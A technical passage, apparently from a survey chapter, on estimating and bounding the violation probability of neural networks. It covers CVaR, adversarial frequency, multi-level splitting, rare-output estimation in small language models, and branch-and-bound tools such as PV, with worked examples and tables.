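For α = 0.1%, the average is taken over the worst 0.1% of scenes. In network A, 0.02% of all scenes cause harm 100 and the remaining 0.08% in this group cause harm 1, so the average is (0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 1) / 0.1 = 20.8. For network B, the shares are 0.001% and 0.099%, which gives 1.99. The value-at-risk is 1 for both networks because, as *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) points out, it does not depend on the size of the outcomes beyond it.

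CVaR is often simplified to the average of L over all draws where L is at least VaR_α(L). For network A, this average would include every violation, or 0.119% of scenes instead of 0.1%, and would equal 17.6. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) warn in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that definitions which agree for continuous losses can differ when the loss distribution has jumps, as it does here.

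| Worst fraction α | CVaR, network A | CVaR, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 20.8 | 1.99 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10.9 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 100 |

At α = 1%, the worst fraction includes every violation of both networks, so CVaR is the expected harm divided by α and adds nothing to the comparison. At α = 0.001%, the worst fraction consists entirely of violations in pedestrian scenes, and CVaR does not distinguish the two networks. CVaR is informative between these extremes, so the assessor has to justify the choice of α as well as the weights.

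If every violation has weight 1, CVaR is the smaller of I[q, s] / α and 1. This value is also the largest violation probability among all distributions whose density is at most 1/α times that of q. The non-parametric robustness in the two-input example used the same kind of set of distributions, with M in place of 1/α.

Rare, very large losses also make the average hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of copyright violations for a medium-sized chatbot platform. Their figures work out to about 216 violations a year, each with a 0.2% chance of leading to a legal claim of about $31,600, or roughly $14,000 a year in total. That is less than one claim every two years, so in most years the cost would be zero. They label the $31,600 a mean on a logarithmic scale, which is normally lower than the ordinary mean needed to calculate an expected loss. If damages follow a log-normal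 distribution with the spread they report, the ordinary mean is about $400,000, which makes the expected cost about 13 times higher. They present the calculation only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

### Other meanings of severity

Harm is different from the size of s, since a classifier that scores "empty road" only 0.01 above "pedestrian" can still cause a death.

The term "adversarial severity" has yet another meaning. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, start from ρ, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, measured by the largest change to any pixel. For a chosen limit ε, they define two statistics over random images:

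adversarial frequency = P(ρ ≤ ε), and adversarial severity = E[ρ given that ρ ≤ ε].

The frequency is the share of images that have at least one adversarial example within ε. It differs from the violation probability because an image counts even if almost no random perturbation would change its label. The severity is the average distance from those images to their nearest adversarial example, and a smaller value is worse because smaller perturbations can change the label. Neither statistic depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

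Adversarial severity, like the average harm per violation, can get worse when a network improves. Suppose five images have distances of 2, 18, 19, 30 and 40, and ε is 20, the limit that Bastani and colleagues used on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The frequency is 3/5 and the severity is 13. If retraining increases the distances of 18 and 19 to 25, the frequency falls to 1/5, but the severity drops to 2, which counts as worse even though no image has become easier to attack. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important and use severity to distinguish between networks with similar frequencies. A short version of the paper, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, by Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, defines only the frequency, but *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still lists both.

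In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), severity u is the size of a sensor fault, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark normally draws u uniformly, but a second test favours mild faults by drawing it from the density 2(1 − u). This is p_w with a uniform q and weight 1 − u, although here the weight reflects an assumption that larger faults are less common. The change preserved all four leaders in the comparison of architectures and 19 of 24 conclusions about whether a method helped or hurt. A similar check with different harm weights would show how much a severity-weighted ranking depends on them.

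## Estimating the probability, and what an estimate of zero shows

In the two-input example, we can calculate the violation probability exactly using geometry. We have no exact formula for a trained network, so the usual approach is to draw inputs from p, run the network on each one and estimate the probability from the values of s.

### Plain random sampling

The simplest estimator draws N independent inputs from p and reports the share that violate the property. Its average over many repetitions is exactly I, the violation probability, for any network with any number of inputs. Its typical error, as a fraction of I, is

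relative standard error = √((1 − I) / (N × I)) ≈ 1 / √(N × I) when I is small.

N × I is the expected number of violations among the draws, so about 100 violations are enough for an error of 10%.

Sometimes no draw violates the property. The chance of this is (1 − I)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−N × I), which falls to 5% when N × I is about 3. So after N draws without a violation, a tester can state with 95% confidence that

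I ≤ 3/N.

The 95% confidence applies to the procedure, not to the result for a particular network. If the true probability is above 3/N, the procedure gives a false bound at most 5% of the time. A tester who applies it to 500 properties could expect up to 25 false bounds. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is 6.9/N.

| Violation probability I | Draws for a 10% relative error | Draws without a violation to bound I at this level |
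|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (c = 1.5) | 700 | 24 |
| 0.005 (c = 1.9) | 20,000 | 600 |
| 0.00005 (c = 1.99) | 2 million | 60,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 3 billion |

The first three rows are cases of the two-input example, and plain sampling handles them easily. It is also often good enough for estimating an average over many images, because a few fragile images usually dominate that average. The last row would take far longer to estimate. On a CIFAR-100 image classifier, Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million draws. At that speed, 3 billion draws would take 25 days and 100 billion more than two years.

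With too few draws, the estimate is usually zero. If I is 10⁻⁹, about 90% of runs with 100 million draws return zero, and the rest return at least 10⁻⁸, ten times the true value. The estimate is still correct on average over all runs, but that doesn't help someone who has done only one.

### Adaptive multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues turned to adaptive multi-level splitting, a method whose basic idea goes back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission. It replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … that rise to zero. An input with s ≥ 0 must also have reached every lower level, so

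I = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the level before).

If each factor is about 0.1, a modest sample can estimate each of them, and eight factors are enough to reach 10⁻⁸. The method is adaptive because it chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs, called particles, from p and compute s for each.
2. Set the level L to the value of s that the top fraction ρ of particles reach, or to 0 if that value is positive.
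3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of particles with s ≥ L.
4. If the running estimate is below the cut-off P_min, stop and report zero.
5. Discard the particles below L, and draw N particles at random from the survivors, with repeats.
6. Apply M random moves to each particle. If L is still below 0, go back to step 2.

After step 5 many particles are identical copies, so the sample gives little information about the region above L. The moves in step 6 spread the copies out without changing the distribution they represent, which is p restricted to inputs with s ≥ L. They are Metropolis–Hastings moves, a standard technique for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Each move proposes a random nearby input. If the proposal lies outside E or has s < L, the particle stays put. Otherwise, it moves there with probability p(new)/p(old), or always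 if the new input is at least as likely as the old one. When p is uniform, it therefore always moves.

This rule works because, with a uniform p, a move from one allowed point to another is as likely as the reverse move, so particles that are already spread evenly over the region stay spread evenly. If they start bunched together, they need enough moves to disperse. Webb and colleagues also adjust the step size during the run, halving it for particles whose proposals fail too often.

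The method needs s to take intermediate values. A tester who sees only the label can only set s to −1 or 1. Then, unless at least a fraction ρ of the first draws violate the property, the level is −1, every particle reaches it, and the running estimate stays at 1 indefinitely.

### A run with ρ = 0.1

In the two-input example, let c = 1.9998. The violating triangle has legs of length 0.0002, so the violation probability is 0.0002²/2 = 2 × 10⁻⁸. The levels below are for an ideal run, with so many well-spread particles that chance does not affect them.

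| Round | Level L | Share of particles with s ≥ L | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.447 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −0.141 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | −0.0445 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −0.0139 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −0.00427 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | −0.00121 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | −0.000247 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

In each of the first seven rounds, the surviving particles occupy a corner triangle with a tenth of the previous area. In round 8, the top tenth of the particles all have positive s, so step 2 sets the level to 0. A fifth of the particles violate the property, so the last factor is 1/5.

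With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per round, this run evaluates the network about 80 million times. If the particles in each round were independent, a factor P would contribute (1 − P)/(N × P) to the squared relative error. The total would be (7 × 9 + 4)/10,000 = 0.0067, which gives a relative error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 7.5 billion draws for the same accuracy. The advantage of splitting grows as violations become rarer, because making them ten times rarer adds only one round to splitting but multiplies the draws needed for plain sampling by ten.

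Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes 8 rounds with ρ = 0.1 and 27 with ρ = 0.5. The theoretical error is smaller with ρ = 0.5, but Webb and colleagues found that larger values of ρ introduced a bias in practice, and they settled on 0.1.

The cut-off is necessary because a property may have no violations at all. At c = 2.1, the levels would be −0.547, −0.241, −0.145 and so on, always approaching −0.1 and never passing it. The running estimate would shrink tenfold each round, and without a cut-off the run would have no reason to stop. With P_min = e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, it stops after 109 rounds in exact arithmetic. (With ordinary rounding, the particles in a two-input example would all end up tied at the corner long before that, so such a run needs a less extreme cut-off.)

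### The 2019 tests

Webb and colleagues first tried the method on the CollisionDetection benchmark, with ρ = 0.1, 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per round. Splitting classified all 500 properties correctly, including the 8 SAT properties that ten billion plain draws had missed.

Only the 172 SAT properties really tested the sampling method, since the other 328 were UNSAT and had no violation to find. The method missed none of the 172, which by the 3/N rule suggests a miss rate below about 1.7%, if these properties are typical of those a tester will meet. But they all concern one small network with six inputs, and a violating region could easily be harder to reach in a larger network.

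Classifying a property correctly is also easier than estimating its probability of violation accurately. The detailed comparison between splitting and plain sampling covered only violation probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, where plain sampling was accurate, and the two methods agreed closely. For rarer violations, thirty runs of splitting agreed closely with one another, but they might all share the same bias.

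The experiments then moved to image classifiers, with uniform perturbations of size ε. The last column follows from the formula for the relative error.

| Network | Plain sampling | Splitting | Smallest probability that plain sampling gets within about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection, 6 inputs | 10¹⁰ draws, 3 minutes | 3 seconds | 10⁻⁸ |
| Small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | 5 × 10⁹ draws, 20 minutes | a few minutes | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
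| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | 5 × 10⁶ draws, 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Webb and colleagues estimated the violation probability for ten test images from each dataset at a range of perturbation sizes ε. The estimates fell smoothly as ε shrank, and they matched those from plain sampling wherever violations were common enough to compare the two. The CIFAR-10 network has about four times as many inputs as the MNIST network, and its estimates needed more moves per round for similar accuracy.

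DenseNet, with about two million parameters, was the largest network. Its estimates also agreed with plain sampling, but that comparison could cover only a small part of the scale, as the last column shows. Memory limited the run to 300 particles, which would give a theoretical relative error of nearly 50% at a probability of 10⁻⁸, even with ideal moves. That error may be acceptable for a quantity that varies over dozens of orders of magnitude, but the estimate would be far from precise.

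### What an estimate of zero shows

A splitting run reports a non-zero estimate only if some particles have reached s ≥ 0. These particles are counterexamples, so they prove SAT, although the estimate may be wrong. An estimate of zero proves neither SAT nor UNSAT. Webb and colleagues call a property with a zero estimate "probably-unsatisfiable" and acknowledge that the evidence is only statistical.

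An estimate of zero shows that the running estimate fell below the cut-off, P_min, but not that the true violation probability is below P_min. The running estimate can only fall, so a run that continued past the cut-off would end with an estimate smaller than P_min. How close that estimate would be to the true probability depends on whether the particles could reach the violations.

The two-input example at c = 2.1 shows how this can fail. The property is UNSAT, and s rises smoothly towards the corner (1, 1), where it peaks at −0.1. Adding neurons can create a narrow spike that makes s positive in a square of side 0.001 around (0.1, 0.1). The violation probability is then 10⁻⁶.

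The first 10,000 particles have only a 1% chance of including one in that square. If none lands there, the survivors of round 1 all lie near the opposite corner, with both inputs above 0.55. A particle can then reach the spike only in a single jump, because the inputs in between have much lower s and step 6 rejects every move onto them. Without such a jump, the particles keep moving towards (1, 1), and with a cut-off of 10⁻²⁰ the run returns zero although the true probability is 10¹⁴ times the cut-off. Ten million plain draws, the number of network runs in one round of splitting, would almost certainly have found the spike.

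An estimate of zero does support an upper bound on I that doesn't depend on the moves, because the first N particles are plain random draws. If none of them violates the property, the 3/N rule gives, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of 0.0003 for N = 10,000 and 0.01 for the 300 particles used on DenseNet. Any lower bound than these requires assuming that the moves explore the whole region above each level. Repeating the run from new starting points helps, but in the spike example each repetition has about a 1% chance of success.

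Even if the moves work perfectly and the true probability is below e⁻²⁵⁰, up to about 10¹²³⁰ images on the 51-level grid may still violate the property.

### Faster estimators and tests with error rates

Many users only need to know whether the violation probability is below some critical level p_c. Baluta and colleagues (2021) built a test for this question from plain sampling. Zhao describes the test as combining sampling with Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. Because the draws are independent, spikes like the one above don't undermine the result. The drawback is that the number of network runs grows in proportion to 1/p_c.

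*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) answers the same question with a variant of splitting. In each round, the method removes only the particle with the lowest s, rather than 90% of the particles. It replaces this particle with a copy of another and moves the copy at random until it is, ideally, independent of the original. The run stops if every particle violates the property. If this has not happened after m removals, the network passes.

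Removing one particle at a time makes the theory exact. With N particles, each removal multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − 1/N. If the replacements are independent, the probability of exceeding the current level falls in random steps whose distribution is known. Tit and colleagues use this distribution to calculate how large m must be so that a network with a violation probability above p_c passes with probability at most α.

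For N = 2, p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 0.001, the test needs 69 removals. With about 50 moves per removal, their typical setting, this takes roughly 3,500 network runs. Plain sampling would need 69 billion draws without a violation to reach the same conclusion. They also report using about four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues. That comparison favours their method a little, since a test with two particles decides whether the probability is above or below a threshold but gives only a crude estimate of its value.

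Reporting the error rate α is better than reporting only an estimate of zero, but α doesn't account for every source of error. The formulas hold only as the number of moves per replacement goes to infinity. In the spike example, two particles would almost certainly miss the violating square, and the test would pass a network whose violation probability is 10,000 times p_c. Tit and colleagues call their procedure complete but not sound, meaning that it passes every network that satisfies the property but may also pass some that violate it.

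Both of these splitting methods treat the network as a black box. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the gradient of s, which gives the direction in which s rises fastest. A gradient is of little use at a sharp threshold, so they replace the levels with gradual weights. An input that falls short of a violation by V gets weight e^(−βV). During the run, β rises from zero, where the particles follow p, towards infinity, where only violations keep any weight.

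They compared the methods on a linear model with a known violation probability, counting each gradient as two network runs. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, gradients helped when the budget was small, but the difference disappeared as the budget grew. At 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were clearly more accurate at every budget. A linear model is the easiest case for gradient methods, because the direction towards the violations is the same everywhere. Gradients would not help with the spike, because from nearly every input they lead to the wrong corner.

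They also warn that rare-event methods tend to underestimate the probability. Most runs give an estimate that is too low and a few give one that is much too high, as in the plain sampling example where 90% of runs returned zero. In a safety assessment, underestimating the probability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Zhao's survey lists fifteen papers since 2019 on estimating probabilistic robustness, most of them on image classification. It considers creating a benchmark for comparing such methods an open problem, though research on language models has produced something close to one.

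### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) study the same integral for text instead of images in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The input distribution p generates a random string of tokens. The model outputs the token with the highest score, so all the randomness comes from the input. The property forbids one particular target token, and s is that token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Wu and Hilton study rare outputs partly because a model may process far more inputs in use than in training.

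Wu and Hilton tested three small transformers, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They used eight input distributions that resembled different kinds of text, such as hexadecimal strings, Python code ending in a colon, and "She screamed:" followed by random capitals. They drew every token independently. To get reference values, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

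Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,000 model runs. If that many plain samples produced no hits, the 3/N rule would give an upper bound of about 0.00005, which is higher than the probability of any target. The methods therefore need to use more than plain sampling to distinguish the most common targets from the rarest.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution q, under which the target token is more common, and correct for this by counting each hit as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. If q makes a string a thousand times more likely, a hit on that string counts as 1/1000. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every string that triggers the target.

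The first importance sampler draws each token independently, using gradients to favour tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The second uses a Metropolis–Hastings random walk over whole strings, changing one token at a time, so it can favour combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and don't search for a triggering input. Quadratic logit decomposition records the final activations for n random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target. About 10⁴ samples can reveal a probability of 10⁻⁸ if both parts contribute equally to the event, but the method has no advantage over plain sampling if only one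 part matters. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate Î against the true value I with the Itakura–Saito loss, I/Î − ln(I/Î) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, and lower is better.

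| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat both activation methods at every size. Treating the tokens independently became less effective as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The best score for four layers, 1.48, is still far from accurate. An estimator that was always 3.8 times too low, or always 11 times too high, would get the same score.

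These results also make methods that return zero look better than they are. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula, which replaced the zeros with a small positive number. They fitted the formula using the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in a real application.

Whether a positive estimate proves SAT depends on the method. An importance sampler gives a positive estimate only after finding a string that triggers the target, so that estimate proves SAT, as it does with splitting. Quadratic logit decomposition can give a positive estimate without finding such a string, because its synthetic activations need not correspond to any text. Its positive estimates therefore don't prove SAT, just as its zero estimates don't prove UNSAT.

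An activation method can estimate a probability even when a search can't find a single example. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any one of them is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

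Quadratic logit decomposition assumes that the two parts of the activation are independent, but its construction only makes them uncorrelated. This assumption proved too crude in experiments. With many more samples, the method's estimates stopped improving while they were still worse than those from importance sampling.

### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply adaptive multi-level splitting to the same benchmark. Small random moves are difficult in text because changing one token can have a large effect. They therefore fit a smooth, heavy-tailed distribution to the model's final activations and run the splitting in that activation space, keeping the same definition of s and using gradients of the fitted distribution to guide the moves.

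They also replace the loss with one that integrates the distance between t and the true value I, weighted by (t + ε)^(−α), over every t between I and the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so such estimates need no adjustment. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same for underestimates and overestimates by the same factor, and a larger α penalises underestimates more. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

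The ranking of the methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, activation-space splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because its errors are mostly overestimates. Both importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens, a problem that Wu and Hilton's adjustment had made less severe.

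The reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain. For a token with probability 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion draws produce the token about four times, and the formula for plain sampling gives a relative error of 48%, which is also the figure Parulekar and Liu report. This error is too small to explain the differences between methods, whose estimates for individual tokens can be wrong by several orders of magnitude, but a benchmark of this kind could not include much rarer tokens.

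Parulekar and Liu's estimates are probabilities under the fitted distribution, which may not match the real activations. On hexadecimal strings, for example, some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. A particle may also reach an activation that no text produces, so a positive estimate doesn't supply a triggering input. They say that the method does not certify safety, and recommend checking its results against actual inputs.

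All of this evidence comes from transformers with at most four layers, given random tokens and producing single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton concede that a developer worried about one token could block it, and that the outputs people fear involve long texts or sequences of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe recent work closer to this situation. Angell and colleagues (2026) fix a prompt and estimate how often a model that samples its output gives a harmful answer. They draw answers from a version of the model steered towards harm and reweight them, as in importance sampling. Jones and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to forecast how the risk grows when a model receives far more prompts.

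## Guaranteed bounds on the violation probability

Sampling always leaves some chance that the true violation probability is higher than the estimate suggests. Branch and bound, the method behind many exact verifiers, can remove that chance. It divides the allowed inputs into boxes and proves that some boxes contain only violations and others contain none. Adding up the probabilities of each kind separately gives an interval that is certain to contain the violation probability.

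### Adding up boxes

Boetius and colleagues use this idea in their tool, PV. They bound the probability that the property holds, but the steps are the same for violations:

1. Start with one box that contains every allowed input, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probability under p.
3. Compute a lower and an upper limit for s on each of them.
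4. If s is at least 0 throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If s is below 0 throughout, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
5. Split each box that is still undecided in two and return to step 2.

The violation probability lies between the two bounds after every round, so a user can stop at any time. The distance between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

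For step 3, PV uses CROWN, which passes linear functions of the inputs through the network instead of ranges. Marzari and colleagues calculate CROWN's bounds for the small network in the interval-bounds example. The upper bound is 24.3, which is below the limit of 25, so CROWN proves the property without the splitting that intervals needed.

The two-input example at c = 1.9, with a uniform p and a true violation probability of 0.005, can be worked through by hand. Interval bounds are exact for this network. To keep the boxes square, each round halves both sides of every undecided box, splitting it into four.

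| Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/16 = 0.0625 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 1/64 ≈ 0.0156 |
| 1/16 | 3 | 0 | 3/256 ≈ 0.0117 |
| 1/32 | 7 | 3/1024 ≈ 0.0029 | 10/1024 ≈ 0.0098 |
| 1/64 | 13 | 15/4096 ≈ 0.0037 | 28/4096 ≈ 0.0068 |
| 1/256 | 51 | 300/65536 ≈ 0.0046 | 351/65536 ≈ 0.0054 |

In the first three rounds, only the box at the corner (1, 1) is undecided. When the side length reaches 1/32, three boxes contain only violations, so the lower bound becomes positive. The method has examined 29 boxes by then, whereas a uniform grid with boxes of that size has 1,024.

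At c = 2.1, the method finishes at the first box. The sum is at most 2 on the whole square, so that box is safe and the upper bound drops to 0. This is ordinary exact verification with the verdict UNSAT.

The undecided boxes lie along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.9. Halving the sides of these boxes roughly doubles the number of undecided boxes and divides the area of each by four, so the interval becomes about half as wide. With d inputs that all affect the boundary, halving the interval's width takes about 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many boxes. This factor is 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

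### The same boxes under another distribution

Whether a box contains violations depends on the network and not on p, so once the boxes are decided, computing bounds under a different input distribution only requires adding up the boxes' probabilities under that distribution. The following table uses the boxes of side 1/32 and the three densities from the earlier comparison.

| Input distribution | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
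|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0029 | 0.005 | 0.0098 |
| Density 4x₁x₂ | 0.0111 | 0.0187 | 0.0355 |
| Density 4(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | 0.0000067 | 0.0000167 | 0.0000668 |

An assessor who is unsure about the distribution can therefore try several without repeating the verification. The bounds may be loose, though, because the boxes were chosen for the uniform distribution. In the last row, the upper bound is ten times the lower bound.

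The method needs the exact probability that an input falls in a given box. This is easy to calculate when the inputs are independent, and Boetius and colleagues also support mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe how inputs depend on one another. For correlated Gaussian inputs, they add a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent Gaussian numbers into correlated ones. They don't account for rounding errors in these calculations, so the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.

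### What a bound proves

A positive lower bound proves SAT, because some box contains only violations and any point in it is a counterexample. This can be a slow way to prove SAT. In the table for c = 1.9, the lower bound takes five rounds to become positive, but running the network once at (1, 1) finds a violation.

If every box is safe, the verdict is UNSAT. A lower bound of zero with a small positive upper bound proves neither SAT nor UNSAT. For example, at c = 1.9 with boxes of side 1/8, the violation probability is between 0 and 0.0156, and the property is SAT. In the interval-bounds example with a limit of 25, splitting the range of x₁ once leaves half of it undecided, so the violation probability under a uniform distribution is between 0 and 0.5, and the property is UNSAT.

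An upper bound of exactly zero proves UNSAT only if the safe boxes cover all of E. When p lacks full support, a box can have probability zero and still be undecided or full of violations.

If a requirement tolerates some violations, the upper bound may be enough to prove that the network meets it. With boxes of side 1/32, the upper bound is 10/1024, or about 0.0098, which proves that the network meets a limit of 0.01 on the violation probability. If the limit is 0.001, the lower bound proves that the network exceeds it.

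PV also handles requirements that combine several probabilities. One of its main uses is checking demographic parity, a fairness requirement that compares how often a network approves members of a disadvantaged and an advantaged group. The requirement is often that the disadvantaged group's approval rate be at least 0.8 times the advantaged group's. Suppose the bounds so far are 0.30 to 0.34 for the disadvantaged group and 0.35 to 0.36 for the advantaged one. The ratio is then at least 0.30/0.36, or about 0.83, so the network meets the requirement and PV can stop. If the bounds didn't settle whether the requirement holds, PV would keep refining both intervals.

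### When the method may never finish

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV always reaches a verdict if the requirement does not hold with exact equality and s equals zero with probability zero.

The two-input example at c = 1.9 shows why the first condition is necessary. Its violation probability is exactly 0.005. If the limit is also 0.005, the network meets it, but the lower bound stays below 0.005 and the upper bound stays above it, so the method never stops splitting. With a slightly stricter limit of 0.0045, the method stops at side 1/256, where the lower bound is about 0.0046, and reports that the network fails. This is correct for the stricter limit, but the network still meets the original one.

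The first condition also fails at c = 2 for the requirement "the violation probability is at most zero", so the upper bound, which is 4⁻ᵏ after k rounds, never reaches zero. The second condition holds because s is zero only at the corner point, so the bounds still converge to the true value.

The same requirement holds with equality at c = 2.1, yet PV reaches an answer there from the first box. The conditions guarantee that PV will finish, but they are not necessary.

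If the second condition fails, the bounds may not converge. Suppose two neurons both copy x₁, and s is the difference between them. Then s is zero everywhere and the violation probability is 1, since ties count as violations. But on a box of side h, interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives s a range from −h to h, so no box is ever decided and the bounds stay at 0 and 1. CROWN's linear bounds would cancel the two copies in this example, but looser bounds on a flat region can cause the same problem in a larger network.

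### Why exact counting is hard

Branch and bound can take a very long time, as complexity theory suggests. On a finite grid of equally likely inputs, finding the violation probability means counting the violating inputs. Marzari and colleagues (2023) show that this counting problem is #P-complete.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems where the goal is to count solutions and each solution is quick to check. An example is counting the true/false assignments that satisfy the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", which 4 of the 8 possible assignments do. A problem is #P-complete if it is #P-hard and belongs to #P.

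The proof builds on the argument that the yes-or-no question is NP-complete. That argument translates logical formulas into networks. Marzari and colleagues show that the translation gives exactly one violating input for each satisfying assignment, so counting the violations also counts the assignments. They needed to show this because not every translation between yes-or-no questions preserves the number of solutions.

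Approximate answers can take much less computation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that about 18,400 random draws are enough to estimate any violation probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

An absolute error of 0.01, however, is too large to distinguish zero from a tiny positive value. For example, if a network encodes a formula with 100 variables and exactly one assignment satisfies it, the violation probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If no assignment satisfies it, the probability is 0. Distinguishing these two values would answer the NP-complete question of exact verification. Estimating a violation probability is therefore hardest close to zero, where safety engineers want the probability to be.

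Marzari and colleagues' exact counting method is slow in practice. For each region, it calls an ordinary verifier twice, once to look for a violating input and once to look for a safe one. If either search proves that no such input exists, the region is decided. Otherwise, the method splits the region. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours. For networks with five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

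Boetius and colleagues point out that #P-hardness does not determine which problems can be solved in practice. Their experiments give some idea of the practical limit.

### Results with few inputs

Their most striking result is a mean time of 21 seconds for problems that took an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, 33 minutes. Both times are for robustness problems on an ACAS Xu network in which only two of the five inputs vary, each by at most 5% of its range. SpaceScanner's developers reported the 33 minutes, using faster hardware. The reference inputs also differed, because the original training data is not public. These differences are unlikely to reverse such a large speed-up, but it applies to a two-dimensional problem.

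Progress is slower when all five inputs vary. The next table gives bounds on the violation probability of three ACAS Xu networks under a uniform distribution. The exact values come from ProVe_SLR, an exact counting tool, whose running times are in brackets.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
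| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

The intervals are correct and useful, but guaranteeing them takes a lot of computation. For network 4,3, about 20,000 random draws would give the violation probability to within 0.17 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is a narrower interval than branch and bound produces in an hour.

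Boetius and colleagues also built a fairness benchmark from US census data, with one to eight discrete inputs such as age, education and working hours. PV took less than 30 minutes with seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values. With four inputs, network size hardly mattered, even for a layer of 10,000 neurons. This suggests that the number of inputs is the main obstacle, although they note that the larger networks learned nothing more complicated than the small ones.

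### Choosing better boxes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to choose where to split a box, instead of splitting it down the middle regardless of where the violations are. Inside an undecided box, they draw points and keep mainly those whose outputs lie close to the boundary between safe and violating. They then fit a regression tree, which divides the box by a series of cuts on single inputs so that points with similar outputs end up together. The pieces become the new boxes, or "probabilistic hulls", and they check each one with CROWN.

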